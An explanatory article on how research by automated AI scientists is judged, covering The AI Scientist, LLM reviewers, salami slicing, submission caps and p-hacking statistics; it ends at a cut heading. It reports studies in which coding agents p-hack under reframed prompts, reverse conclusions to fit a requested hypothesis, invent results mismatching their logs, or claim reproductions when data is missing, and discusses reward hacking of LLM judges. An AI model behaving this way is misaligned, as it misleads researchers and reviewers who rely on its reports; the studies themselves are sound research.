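# Judging the research output of automated AI scientists when peer review can be gamed

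## What AI scientists produce and how it is judged

An AI scientist is an artificial intelligence system that carries out most or all of a research project, from the first idea to the written paper. These systems combine large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, with tools that search the literature and run code. The best-known ones do research in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

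The best documented of these systems is The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic partners. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented a first version that modified code templates written by people. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presented a version that didn't use the templates. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes both versions.

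### From idea to manuscript

A person gives the system a broad topic. An LLM then proposes research directions, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan of experiments, and adds them to an archive. The system then queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and discards any idea that is too similar to published work.

The experiments use a tree search. The system writes several versions of an experiment, runs them, and branches again from the promising ones. Each node of the tree holds a plan, the code, the measured results and the plots. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. If the code runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots and marks the node as buggy if any are unclear or misleading. An LLM chooses which working nodes to refine, based on performance figures, the course of training and the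 quality of the plots.

This search has four stages: building a basic prototype, tuning settings, doing the main research, and running ablations (experiments that remove or change one component to see what it contributed). After each stage, an LLM evaluator picks the most promising node, and the next stage starts from there. The system also repeats some experiments with different random starting values so the paper can report an average and a spread.

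Another model uses the logged results to write a paper in the format of a machine-learning conference, searches for citations and checks figures against their captions. Finally, an LLM reviewer (a large language model asked to assess a paper and usually score it) grades the paper.

Producing these papers is cheap. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, estimated that a passable paper takes around $140 and 15 hours. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that off-the-shelf coding agents, working from start to finish, produced 117 papers for about $9 each.

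### Peer review and the workshop test

Peer review is the usual way of deciding which research deserves publication. A journal's editors or a conference's chairs send the manuscript to a few independent experts, who write comments and often give a score. A more senior person then weighs the reviews and decides, a step that computer scientists call meta-review. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that most reviewers are early-career researchers who work unpaid. Their workload is growing fast. AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before.

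The verdicts are noisy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

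Sakana AI and its partners put their system through this process in 2025. They chose a workshop at ICLR, one of the top machine-learning conferences. Workshops are side meetings for preliminary work and are easier to get into. This one accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference. The workshop's theme was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. The organisers and the ICLR leadership agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which.

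The team selected its three submissions in two stages. According to Yamada and colleagues, the system generated around forty ideas, and the researchers picked three that fit the workshop and seemed likely to interest its audience. The system then ran each idea through the full pipeline several times with different random seeds, and the researchers read the manuscripts and kept the best one for each idea. They chose from 24 write-ups for the idea that eventually succeeded. Nobody edited the text, code or figures of the chosen papers. The team compares its role to that of a professor deciding which student's work is ready to send out, and says it wanted to learn whether the system could produce one paper that would pass review, not how often it could do so.

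One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had settled on rules for AI-generated work. The organisers therefore never carried out a meta-review, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory still have rejected the paper, although they told the team that acceptance was very likely.

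Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted by Scientific American, thought a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. That seems fair, and if anything generous to the AI system, since three average submissions would have yielded about two acceptances and these three had already passed a selection step. The authors do not claim much more. They reviewed all three papers themselves and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

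They also read the code and found a problem in the successful paper. The paper used made-up arithmetic expressions to test whether a certain penalty during training helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it does not. Such an experiment requires a held-out test, meaning data or tasks kept away from the system under study and used only for scoring. But about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so the network had already seen much of what was supposed to be new. Neither of the two reviews that the team published mentions the overlap, one of many kinds of error that reviewers miss.

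### The automated reviewer

Three papers are too few to compare one version of the system with another, so Lu and colleagues built an LLM reviewer called the Automated Reviewer. The model writes five independent reviews of a paper following the NeurIPS guidelines, then merges them into one verdict in the role of senior decision-maker. The team compared these verdicts with ICLR's actual decisions. As a human baseline, they used how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's in the more recent of the two NeurIPS experiments.

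The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers. Flipping a coin gives 50%.

| | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

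The 2025 row is the better test because the model cannot have seen those decisions in its training data. In that row, the reviewer ties with the human committee, and comparing their accuracy gives a p-value of 0.921. This means that if there were really no difference between them, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur with probability 0.921. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The test therefore found no sign of a gap, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good. The comparison also sets ICLR papers against NeurIPS papers, a mismatch the authors acknowledge.

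The human committee and the Automated Reviewer tie on average, but the error columns show that they make opposite mistakes. The committee rejected about half of the good papers, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the bad ones. Good and bad here are defined by the conference's decision. The Automated Reviewer's leniency may do little harm when it is helping a human author improve a draft, but it is the worse of the two errors when grading a system that can write hundreds of papers.

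The team then used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers that The AI Scientist wrote with different underlying models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models earned higher scores (p < 0.00001), and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation. Sakana AI called this a "clear scaling law" and expects future versions to be substantially more capable. But every score comes from the Automated Reviewer, which might rate papers more highly for better science or just for smoother prose and tidier figures. Both probably contribute to the trend, and the scores alone cannot show how much each does.

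LLM reviewers have improved since. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. A better reviewer's scores match a paper's quality more closely, but they are still based only on the paper.

### How good research agents are in late 2026

On tasks with a fixed metric, agents have already beaten human experts in several published trials, including one safety-related task in which weaker models help train stronger ones. Open-ended research has gone less well. In "shadow evaluations" reported in August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model usage, and asked original authors to grade the results. The agents handled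 all of the engineering, including debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete manuscripts. The graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then responded to criticism by adding caveats. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The models tested are also older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company describes as the best model for software engineering to date. But poor engineering did not hold the August agents back, so better coding alone would not overturn the result.

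### What a judge wants and what a judge sees

Someone who judges research wants to know whether the findings are true and useful, but has to judge from a manuscript, a reviewer's score, or a number of papers. With human authors, this evidence has been at least loosely related to the quality of the findings, partly because a convincing paper took months to produce and most of that time went into the research.

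The 117 cheap papers show how much a manuscript's score can differ from the quality of the work behind it. Zhang and colleagues first scored them with an LLM reviewer that saw only the manuscripts. Papers by the best of the three agents, Claude Code, averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025. When AI reviewers also inspected the code and logs, the scores of all three agents fell, Claude Code's by 0.85 points. The researchers themselves compared the papers with the files and found reported results that did not match the underlying output in 5% of Codex's papers and 77% of Kimi Code's. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference.

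Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure of what people care about once they make it a target. Gaming here means raising a measure of research quality or output without raising the quality. Reward hacking is the special case where an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. Definitions vary. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion and found no significant case. Some of their collaborators argued that settling too early on a negative result comes close to this.

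### Where gaming comes from

Gaming does not require anyone to intend a deception, and it can enter at three different points.

A researcher may ask an agent for a significant result, or for a paper that will be accepted. An honest user can do this without noticing. The AI Scientist includes a prompt that describes the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". The prompt isn't dishonest, but it makes publication the goal, and an agent that follows instructions well will pursue that goal.

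Even if every paper comes from an honest process, keeping only those that score best favors lucky papers, because scores are partly luck. The second NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. If ten papers of that standard each have an independent 17% chance, the probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. A developer could then truthfully report the acceptance and leave out the other nine papers. The same selection can happen automatically inside a system. The tree search keeps whichever branch an LLM selects, and in the 2024 version Lu and colleagues let review scores from finished papers feed into the next round of ideas.

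**Training for approval.** Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high rating. If the rating comes from a person or an LLM reviewing a paper, training strengthens whatever pleases that reviewer, including habits that hide weaknesses the reviewer would have marked down. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research quality could drive quick progress through this kind of training. An unreliable judge would train models to write papers that exploit its blind spots. A habit learned in training also carries over to every project the model works on, whatever the user asks for, whereas a slanted request affects only one project.

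## Splitting work into many papers

Counting papers is the simplest way to measure research output, but it rewards dividing one piece of work into several thin papers. Academics call this salami slicing, and their name for the thinnest slice that a journal or conference will accept is the least publishable unit. The practice is much older than AI scientists, and the journalist William Broad wrote about the least publishable unit in *Science* in 1981. Fortnow argues in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that students and young professors in theoretical computer science publish far more than they used to, often at the least publishable unit, because the field relies more on metrics. Fortnow adds that computer scientists, like university deans, often judge by counting papers.

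Splitting a large project into several papers is sometimes reasonable, because the project may answer separate questions for separate audiences and a short paper is easier to check. Splitting becomes gaming when the papers share the same data and readers would learn more from a single paper. It can also distort the evidence, because someone who pools the literature may count the same data twice. *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (Tramèr et al., 1997) examined an extreme version, in which trials of an anti-nausea drug were published more than once without disclosure. Including the duplicates made the drug look 23% more effective than it was.

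### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a researcher has finished a study that would have a 60% chance of acceptance as a single paper (the numbers here are invented). The expected number of accepted papers is then 0.6. If the researcher instead splits the study into four papers with a 30% chance each, the expected number doubles to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, although each paper is weaker and the split adds no new findings. Splitting the study into four raises the expected number whenever each paper has more than a 15% chance of acceptance.

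The effort of writing extra manuscripts used to discourage splitting. In the example, three extra manuscripts bring 0.6 extra acceptances, or one for every five manuscripts. If a manuscript takes a month to write, each additional acceptance takes five months, which most researchers would do better to spend on a new study. At the $9 per paper that Zhang and colleagues reported for coding agents, which included running the experiments, each additional acceptance costs $45. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, recounts that the researcher Raphael Wimmer needed 54 seconds just to have an AI tool write up an experiment that Wimmer had never run.

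Cheap papers also make it easy to keep trying. Review scores are partly luck, so a rejected paper may succeed elsewhere without any improvement. A paper with a 25% chance on each try has a 1 − 0.75³ chance of at least one acceptance in three tries, or about 58%. Resubmission helps the fragments more than the whole study, since the whole study had less room to improve its odds:

| | Expected acceptances, one try each | Expected acceptances, up to three tries each | Expected submissions to review, up to three tries each |
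|---|---|---|---|
| One whole paper, 60% per try | 0.6 | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| Four fragments, 30% per try | 1.2 | 2.6 | 8.8 |

These figures treat each try as independent. Real tries are less so, because a glaring flaw will put off most reviewers. But the last column matters even if the exact numbers are off. The author pays a few dollars for each fragment, and unpaid reviewers do most of the remaining work.

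### How counting selects for weak methods

Counting can also make the research itself worse, even if nobody sets out to game anything. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated a population of 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a statistical power W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort e. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. The chance that a false hypothesis produces a positive result is

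α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Laboratories earn credit by publishing, and only positive results on new hypotheses count as new findings. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a laboratory with a lot of credit founds a new one that copies its methods with small random changes.

The laboratories start with power W = 0.8 and effort e = 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5% and makes 36% of positive findings false. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort evolve, effort fell towards its minimum of 1. At that minimum, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 67%, and 88% of positive findings are false. Letting laboratories replicate each other's work slowed the decline but did not stop it, even with a heavy penalty for a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate.

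This is a simulation, and a different set of rewards would give a different result. But the mechanism fits AI scientists fairly well, because a developer who tries many prompts and models and keeps the version that gets the most papers accepted is running the same kind of selection. A developer can also go through several versions of an agent in a week, while human laboratories take years to train the next generation of researchers.

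### The rise in submissions

The best-known figures come from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold during those last two years, according to 闻乐.

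Conference submissions have grown too. *Explaining the New Policies*, by the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists about 800 submissions to STOC in each of 2025 and 2026, and 60,000 to ICLR 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers for STOC 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. After they introduced the rules, STOC's public list still reached 1,665 papers, although some may have been removed at a later deadline.

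More submissions do not necessarily mean more slicing, because the total also rises when more people do research or when each person does more real research. Verma notes that AAAI's 29,000 submissions for 2026 came from 75,000 different authors. Two of arXiv's observations are more relevant. Boboris says that open repositories in general are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author, and Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, quotes arXiv as seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" as well as more salami papers. That judgement comes from people who read a great many submissions, but it does not include a count of salami papers.

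Health research has a better count, based on NHANES, a large US survey of health and nutrition whose data anyone can download. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 from the start of 2024 to early October. An author can easily produce another such paper by swapping in a different factor or disease. Some papers also used only part of the available years without explaining why. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, and the researchers suspected that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) played a part, but they could not show how any particular paper was produced.

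Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who use AI, and very little directly measures fragmentation by autonomous agents. Some developers advertise how many papers their systems produce, as Analemma has done with FARS, but a high count could come from many separate ideas or from a few ideas split across many papers. The count also depends on how a system is designed. Sakana AI submitted only one of the 24 write-ups of its successful workshop idea, but a developer who wanted a high count could have reported all 24 as papers.

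An agent has no career to advance, so it has no obvious reason to split its work unless a user asks for many papers or its training rewarded writing them. To test this, researchers could give agents the same finished results, reward some for each accepted paper and others for the overall value of what they report, and compare how many manuscripts each group writes.

### Limits on submissions

The most direct response is to cap submissions, as arXiv has done since October 1, 2026. Each person may submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit, which applies across all subject areas combined, 闻乐 explains. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out a reasonable pace for authors who use AI.

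A cap of two papers a month removes the gain from splitting only for people who work fast. In the invented example, someone who finishes one study a month can submit either the whole paper or two fragments, and either choice gives 0.6 expected acceptances. Someone who finishes a study every two months can still submit all four fragments. The cap may be enough for arXiv's immediate purpose. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time.

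The cap did not bring the total down. arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That isn't very surprising, because 21,076 people submitting two papers each would reach that number. One month is also too short to tell how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

A group can easily evade the rule because it applies to the person who submits and not to the co-authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, therefore expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. Five co-authors can submit ten papers a month that way, and a company with an AI scientist and fifty willing employees could submit a hundred.

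Conferences close this gap by counting every listed author. STOC allows each person to appear on at most five submissions, and ICLR allows 20, or one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. ICLR's limit is so high that its submissions tripled anyway. Counting every author also penalises people who collaborate widely, such as heads of large laboratories.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tries to balance the two problems. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) that TMLR's submissions tripled in a year and its single-author submissions grew thirteenfold. Under the journal's new yearly quota, a paper with more authors uses up less of each author's allowance, but the discount is smaller than an equal split would give. Someone who always writes alone may submit two papers a year, and someone who always writes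 in a group of nine may submit nine, whereas an equal split would allow eighteen. So nine active researchers gain nothing by adding each other's names to every paper, because they could submit eighteen papers separately but only nine together. But a lone author can still raise their limit from two papers to nine by recruiting eight people who have no papers of their own.

Caps can also hurt honest researchers. Avasthi (2026), in a post drafted with the help of an AI model, objects that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to its moderators' time, when a person working with agents can now get from a question to a result in days. The rules of different venues can also conflict. STOC requires authors to submit every paper to arXiv before its own deadline, so a lone author who wants to use all five STOC places has to spread the arXiv submissions over three calendar months. A cap also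 treats three strong, separate results the same way as three slices of one weak result. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, notes that work done almost entirely by AI and good enough for a major theory conference is becoming more frequent, so these problems will probably grow.

### Judging a few chosen works

Another approach is to limit how many papers hiring committees consider. A group of theory faculty has proposed a limit of three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, with no limit on earlier ones. Fortnow quotes the statement with approval and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality over quantity.

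Parts of Europe already do something similar. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes hiring committees that ask for three papers, and says the main German and Dutch research funders and the UK's national assessment of universities also look at a limited number of works. An applicant to such a committee has little reason to split a strong paper, because papers beyond the third barely matter. The practice is far from universal, though. Every committee Huiberts has sat on worked this way, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

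I think simply counting papers was the wrong approach here even before AI, and the three-paper rule deals with fragmentation better than a cap does.

However, it depends on the committee reading the papers. As a department chair, Fortnow asked each candidate for one paper, but it was not clear that anyone always read it.

The rule is also weaker against mass production than against slicing. Someone who generates a hundred papers and submits the best three has had a hundred chances to get lucky. This is the main problem for an AI scientist, since its developer can choose three showpieces from thousands of runs. A careful reader can still tell whether those three papers are good, but to learn how good the system usually is, the reader also needs to know how many papers it wrote and what they cost, or to read a random sample of them.

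### Asking authors to explain their papers

The same group of theory faculty wants committees to test how well candidates understand their own work, for example with a talk at a blackboard. Similarly, STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require every submission to include a 20- to 30-minute video talk by a listed author who is visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

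In August 2026, Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tried questioning authors live, according to 机器之心. Shah picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to talk. Seven meetings took place. In one, the author answered every question. In three, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. In the other three, each about a single-author paper, the author could not answer basic questions, such as where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. Because Shah chose from papers already heading for rejection, the results are weak evidence about submissions in general.

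The interviews took Shah 20 to 25 hours and covered eight papers, including one whose author did not show up. At that rate, the 1,665 papers on STOC's list would take around 4,700 hours. Shah and colleagues therefore built greCAPTCHA, an automated exam that writes questions about a paper for its author to answer under supervision. They tested it on 31 researchers, each of whom answered questions about one of their own papers and an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen own-paper score is higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time. But even at the best setting, about 20% of the verdicts were wrong, which is far too many to justify rejecting papers. Some participants also pointed out that a co-author may have done the part of the work being asked about.

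None of this transfers easily to a paper with no human author. STOC avoids the problem by requiring all listed authors to be human, so a person has to take responsibility for the paper and learn it well enough to present it. That slows down anyone submitting machine-written papers in bulk. Questioning the AI scientist itself would achieve much less, because a language model can discuss a paper fluently even if its experiments never took place.

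Understanding a paper also doesn't make it right. The one TMLR author who answered every question had made a major error in a main result, which Shah found and the author admitted. Conversely, results can be correct before anyone is able to give a talk about them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. A computer had already checked the Unique Games proof and some of the others.

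## Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

Besides splitting one study's findings across several papers, a researcher can produce more findings from the same data by trying several analyses and reporting the one that looks statistically significant as if it were the only one tried. This is called p-hacking.

Suppose a researcher tests whether a tutoring programme improves exam results, and in fact it has no effect. Comparing all the pupils gives a p-value of 0.40, so the researcher looks at girls only, then boys, then the weakest pupils. Searching through subgroups is a popular way to p-hack, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods whose authors coined the term. The researcher also tries using maths marks instead of the average mark, leaving out pupils who missed many lessons, and adjusting for parents' income. Eventually one combination, say the maths marks of girls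 who attended regularly, gives p = 0.03. The researcher writes a paper about girls and maths and does not mention the other analyses.

Every number in that paper is correct, and each choice is defensible on its own. The researcher may believe the last analysis was the right one all along.

Researchers can also keep rewording a prompt until an AI model gives them the answer they hoped for, as Kosch and Feger (2025) warn in *Prompt-Hacking*. Each rewording is another try, even if the researchers report only the final prompt.

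### The chance of a false positive

Let α be the threshold for significance, usually 0.05. If there is no real effect, one test comes out significant with probability α and non-significant with probability 1 − α. If a researcher runs k independent tests, the probability that all of them come out non-significant is (1 − α)^k. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^k.

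With α = 0.05, this is 5% for one test, 23% for five, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the chance of at least one false positive falls back to just under 5%. But the correction only works if the count includes every analysis the researcher would have been willing to report. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) found in *Inference After Coding Agents* that AI agents often try to correct their own results this way, but the corrections fail because the agents decide which analyses to count after looking at the data.

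### What the search does to a literature

The damage to a whole field also depends on how many of the hypotheses that researchers test are true. Call that share π, and let W again stand for statistical power. The share of positive findings that are true is

πW / (πW + (1 − π)α).

Suppose 1,000 hypotheses are tested, of which 10% are true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Of the 100 true hypotheses, 80 produce a positive finding. Of the 900 false ones, 45 do. So 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true. The simulated laboratories in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* start with these same rates.

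If every researcher tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, about 577 of the 900 false hypotheses produce a positive finding. The search also helps with true hypotheses, but there are only 100 of them, so at most 15% of the positive findings (100 of 677) are true. If the search did not help with true hypotheses at all, the share would be 12%.

Ioannidis's 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* made this kind of calculation famous. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) applies the worry to AI agents and argues that easy-to-produce publishable results will further dilute an already weak signal.

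The published record looks selected. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Among those that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings (no detectable effect) in their abstracts. In the example above, honest researchers who published everything would report null findings 87.5% of the time. P-hacking is only one possible reason for the gap. Journals may reject null results, authors may never write them up, and political scientists may test hypotheses that are true more often than one time in ten.

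### Why real analyses overlap

The formula for k tests assumes that the tests are independent, but analyses of the same data rarely are. If the researcher drops five pupils out of 500, the p-value hardly changes, so the second analysis adds little chance of a false positive. Data Colada calls it slow p-hacking when the p-value changes only slightly from one analysis to the next. Switching to a different exam can change the p-value much more.

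The table shows how much this matters for a search through 20 analyses. It assumes two-sided tests whose statistics are normally distributed and equally correlated with each other. The last column again assumes that 10% of hypotheses are true and that power is 80%. Its lower figures apply if searching doesn't help find true effects, and its upper figures apply if searching finds all of them.

| | Chance of at least one false positive | Share of positive findings that are true |
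|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 5% | 64% |
| 20 analyses, correlation 0.9 | 16% | 36–42% |
| 20 analyses, correlation 0.5 | 42% | 17–21% |
| 20 independent analyses | 64% | 12–15% |

So 64% is an overestimate for most real searches of this size. But even when the analyses are very similar, searching triples the false-positive rate, and most positive findings are false.

An agent can also make up for the overlap by running more analyses. The blog post *editorial screening when science is cheap* summarises an economics paper estimating that coding agents have made this kind of search about 170 times cheaper. Journals usually ask authors for some robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with different choices to see whether the result survives. The paper estimates that to keep false discoveries at a conventional level, a journal would now need about 7,000 such checks per paper instead of about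 50, which the post reasonably calls unworkable.

Some studies leave less room than others to search for a significant result. In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes examined 13,440 hypothesis tests published in 25 leading economics journals in 2015, before coding agents existed. They found much less selective reporting in randomised trials than in studies using instrumental variables, a method for estimating cause and effect without an experiment. Almost a quarter of the marginally significant claims in the instrumental-variables papers were misleading. Data Colada disputes the comparison because p-hacking that changes p-values in small steps leaves a cluster of results just below 0.05, while p-hacking that changes them in big jumps leaves a smaller one, so the experiments may only look cleaner. Still, a trial with one agreed outcome and a fixed sample gives an agent fewer choices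 than a large survey does.

### Asking agents for a significant result

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (February 2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested whether coding agents would p-hack on request. They asked two agents, one running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, to analyse the data from four published papers with null results. They used eight versions of the prompt and ran every combination of paper, prompt and agent ten times, for a total of 640 sessions.

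When a prompt openly asked for significant results, both agents refused and called the request misconduct. But when a prompt framed the request differently, the agents searched through the possible analyses and returned inflated estimates. According to the summary of this work in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), neutral prompts and prompts that only hinted at a preferred direction shifted the estimates modestly.

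Using papers with null results was a good choice, because an inflated estimate is easy to spot next to a published figure close to zero. But the number of sessions makes the study look broader than it is, because there were only four datasets and the ten repeats show how consistent an agent is on one dataset.

Refusal also depends on the model and the kind of request. Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか*, tested whether three chatbots would carry out two practices. One was removing outliers after seeing that a result was not significant. Claude always refused, ChatGPT did it 30% of the time and Gemini did it more than 80% of the time. The other was optional stopping, in which a researcher keeps collecting data and testing it until the result becomes significant. Each new test adds another chance of a false positive, but the practice looks much more innocent than deleting data.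 All three chatbots went along with it at least 75% of the time.

Kawahara and Iwase stress that these safeguards are probabilistic, so a user who gets a refusal can just ask again. The multiple-testing formula applies here too. If a chatbot complies 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Repeated requests also mattered in a test of outright fraud. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that Claude models were the most resistant when users kept asking, while versions of Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. One of the two people behind the project works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but took part in a personal capacity.

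### Bending the analysis and bending the conclusion

Most discussions of p-hacking are about researchers who change the sample, the outcome or the model until the estimate looks better. But a researcher can also leave the estimates alone and describe them too favourably. In the tutoring example, that would mean reporting all 20 comparisons, of which one is significant, and concluding that the programme works.

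In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They built on an earlier project in which 73 teams of human researchers used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Each agent did it 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a confirmatory prompt, which told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, fitted its models and wrote a conclusion.

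| | Neutral prompt | Confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates significantly favouring the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs concluding that the hypothesis is supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates significantly favouring the hypothesis | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs concluding that the hypothesis is supported | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed between the neutral and confirmatory prompts, but its verdict reversed. Its plans help explain how this happened. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, for example that at least four of six coefficients had to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only eight did, and the number of conclusions that quoted such a rule fell from ten to two. Of the 12 runs without a rule, at least ten found support. Claude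 Code rarely loosened a rule it had written down, although in one run its planned test was not significant and it relied on a more lenient count of results instead.

Codex mostly resisted, but it used more either/or rules, which count the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures of immigration gives a significant result. Having two chances nearly doubles the false-positive rate if the tests are independent.

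The claim that the estimates did not move is uncertain, because twenty runs per group can miss a modest shift and the changes that did appear went in the requested direction. The share of Codex's estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. A slightly biased analysis would produce such a drop, though Alizadeh and colleagues take it as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choice of analyses. The drop could also be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap.

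The percentages also cover every model that an agent fitted, including those that had little effect on its conclusion. An agent could fit the same 50 models under both prompts and highlight a different one under each, and the percentages would not change. This may partly explain why Miao and colleagues found that assigning agents opposing beliefs did move the estimates, since they looked at the one analysis each agent chose to report.

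Human researchers' conclusions don't always match their estimates either. Among the 73 teams, the share of supportive estimates explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. But nobody gave those teams a confirmatory prompt, so it's unclear whether people would have reversed their verdicts as Claude Code did.

A reader can catch a conclusion that misstates the results by comparing the text with a full table of estimates, which takes some time but no new data. Such a conclusion poses the greatest risk to people and automated judges that read only the summary. An analysis chosen for its results is harder to catch, because the estimates that would reveal the choice are missing from the paper.

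Pressure to confirm a finding can also lead an agent to report a result when it should report none. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of published studies from the studies' own materials. For some tasks the data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. With neutral prompts, Claude Code did this every time and Codex did it 90% of the time. With prompts that encouraged them to confirm the original result, the rates fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Accuracy across all tasks stayed the same or improved, so an overall score would not have revealed the problem.

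### Experimenters with a product to launch

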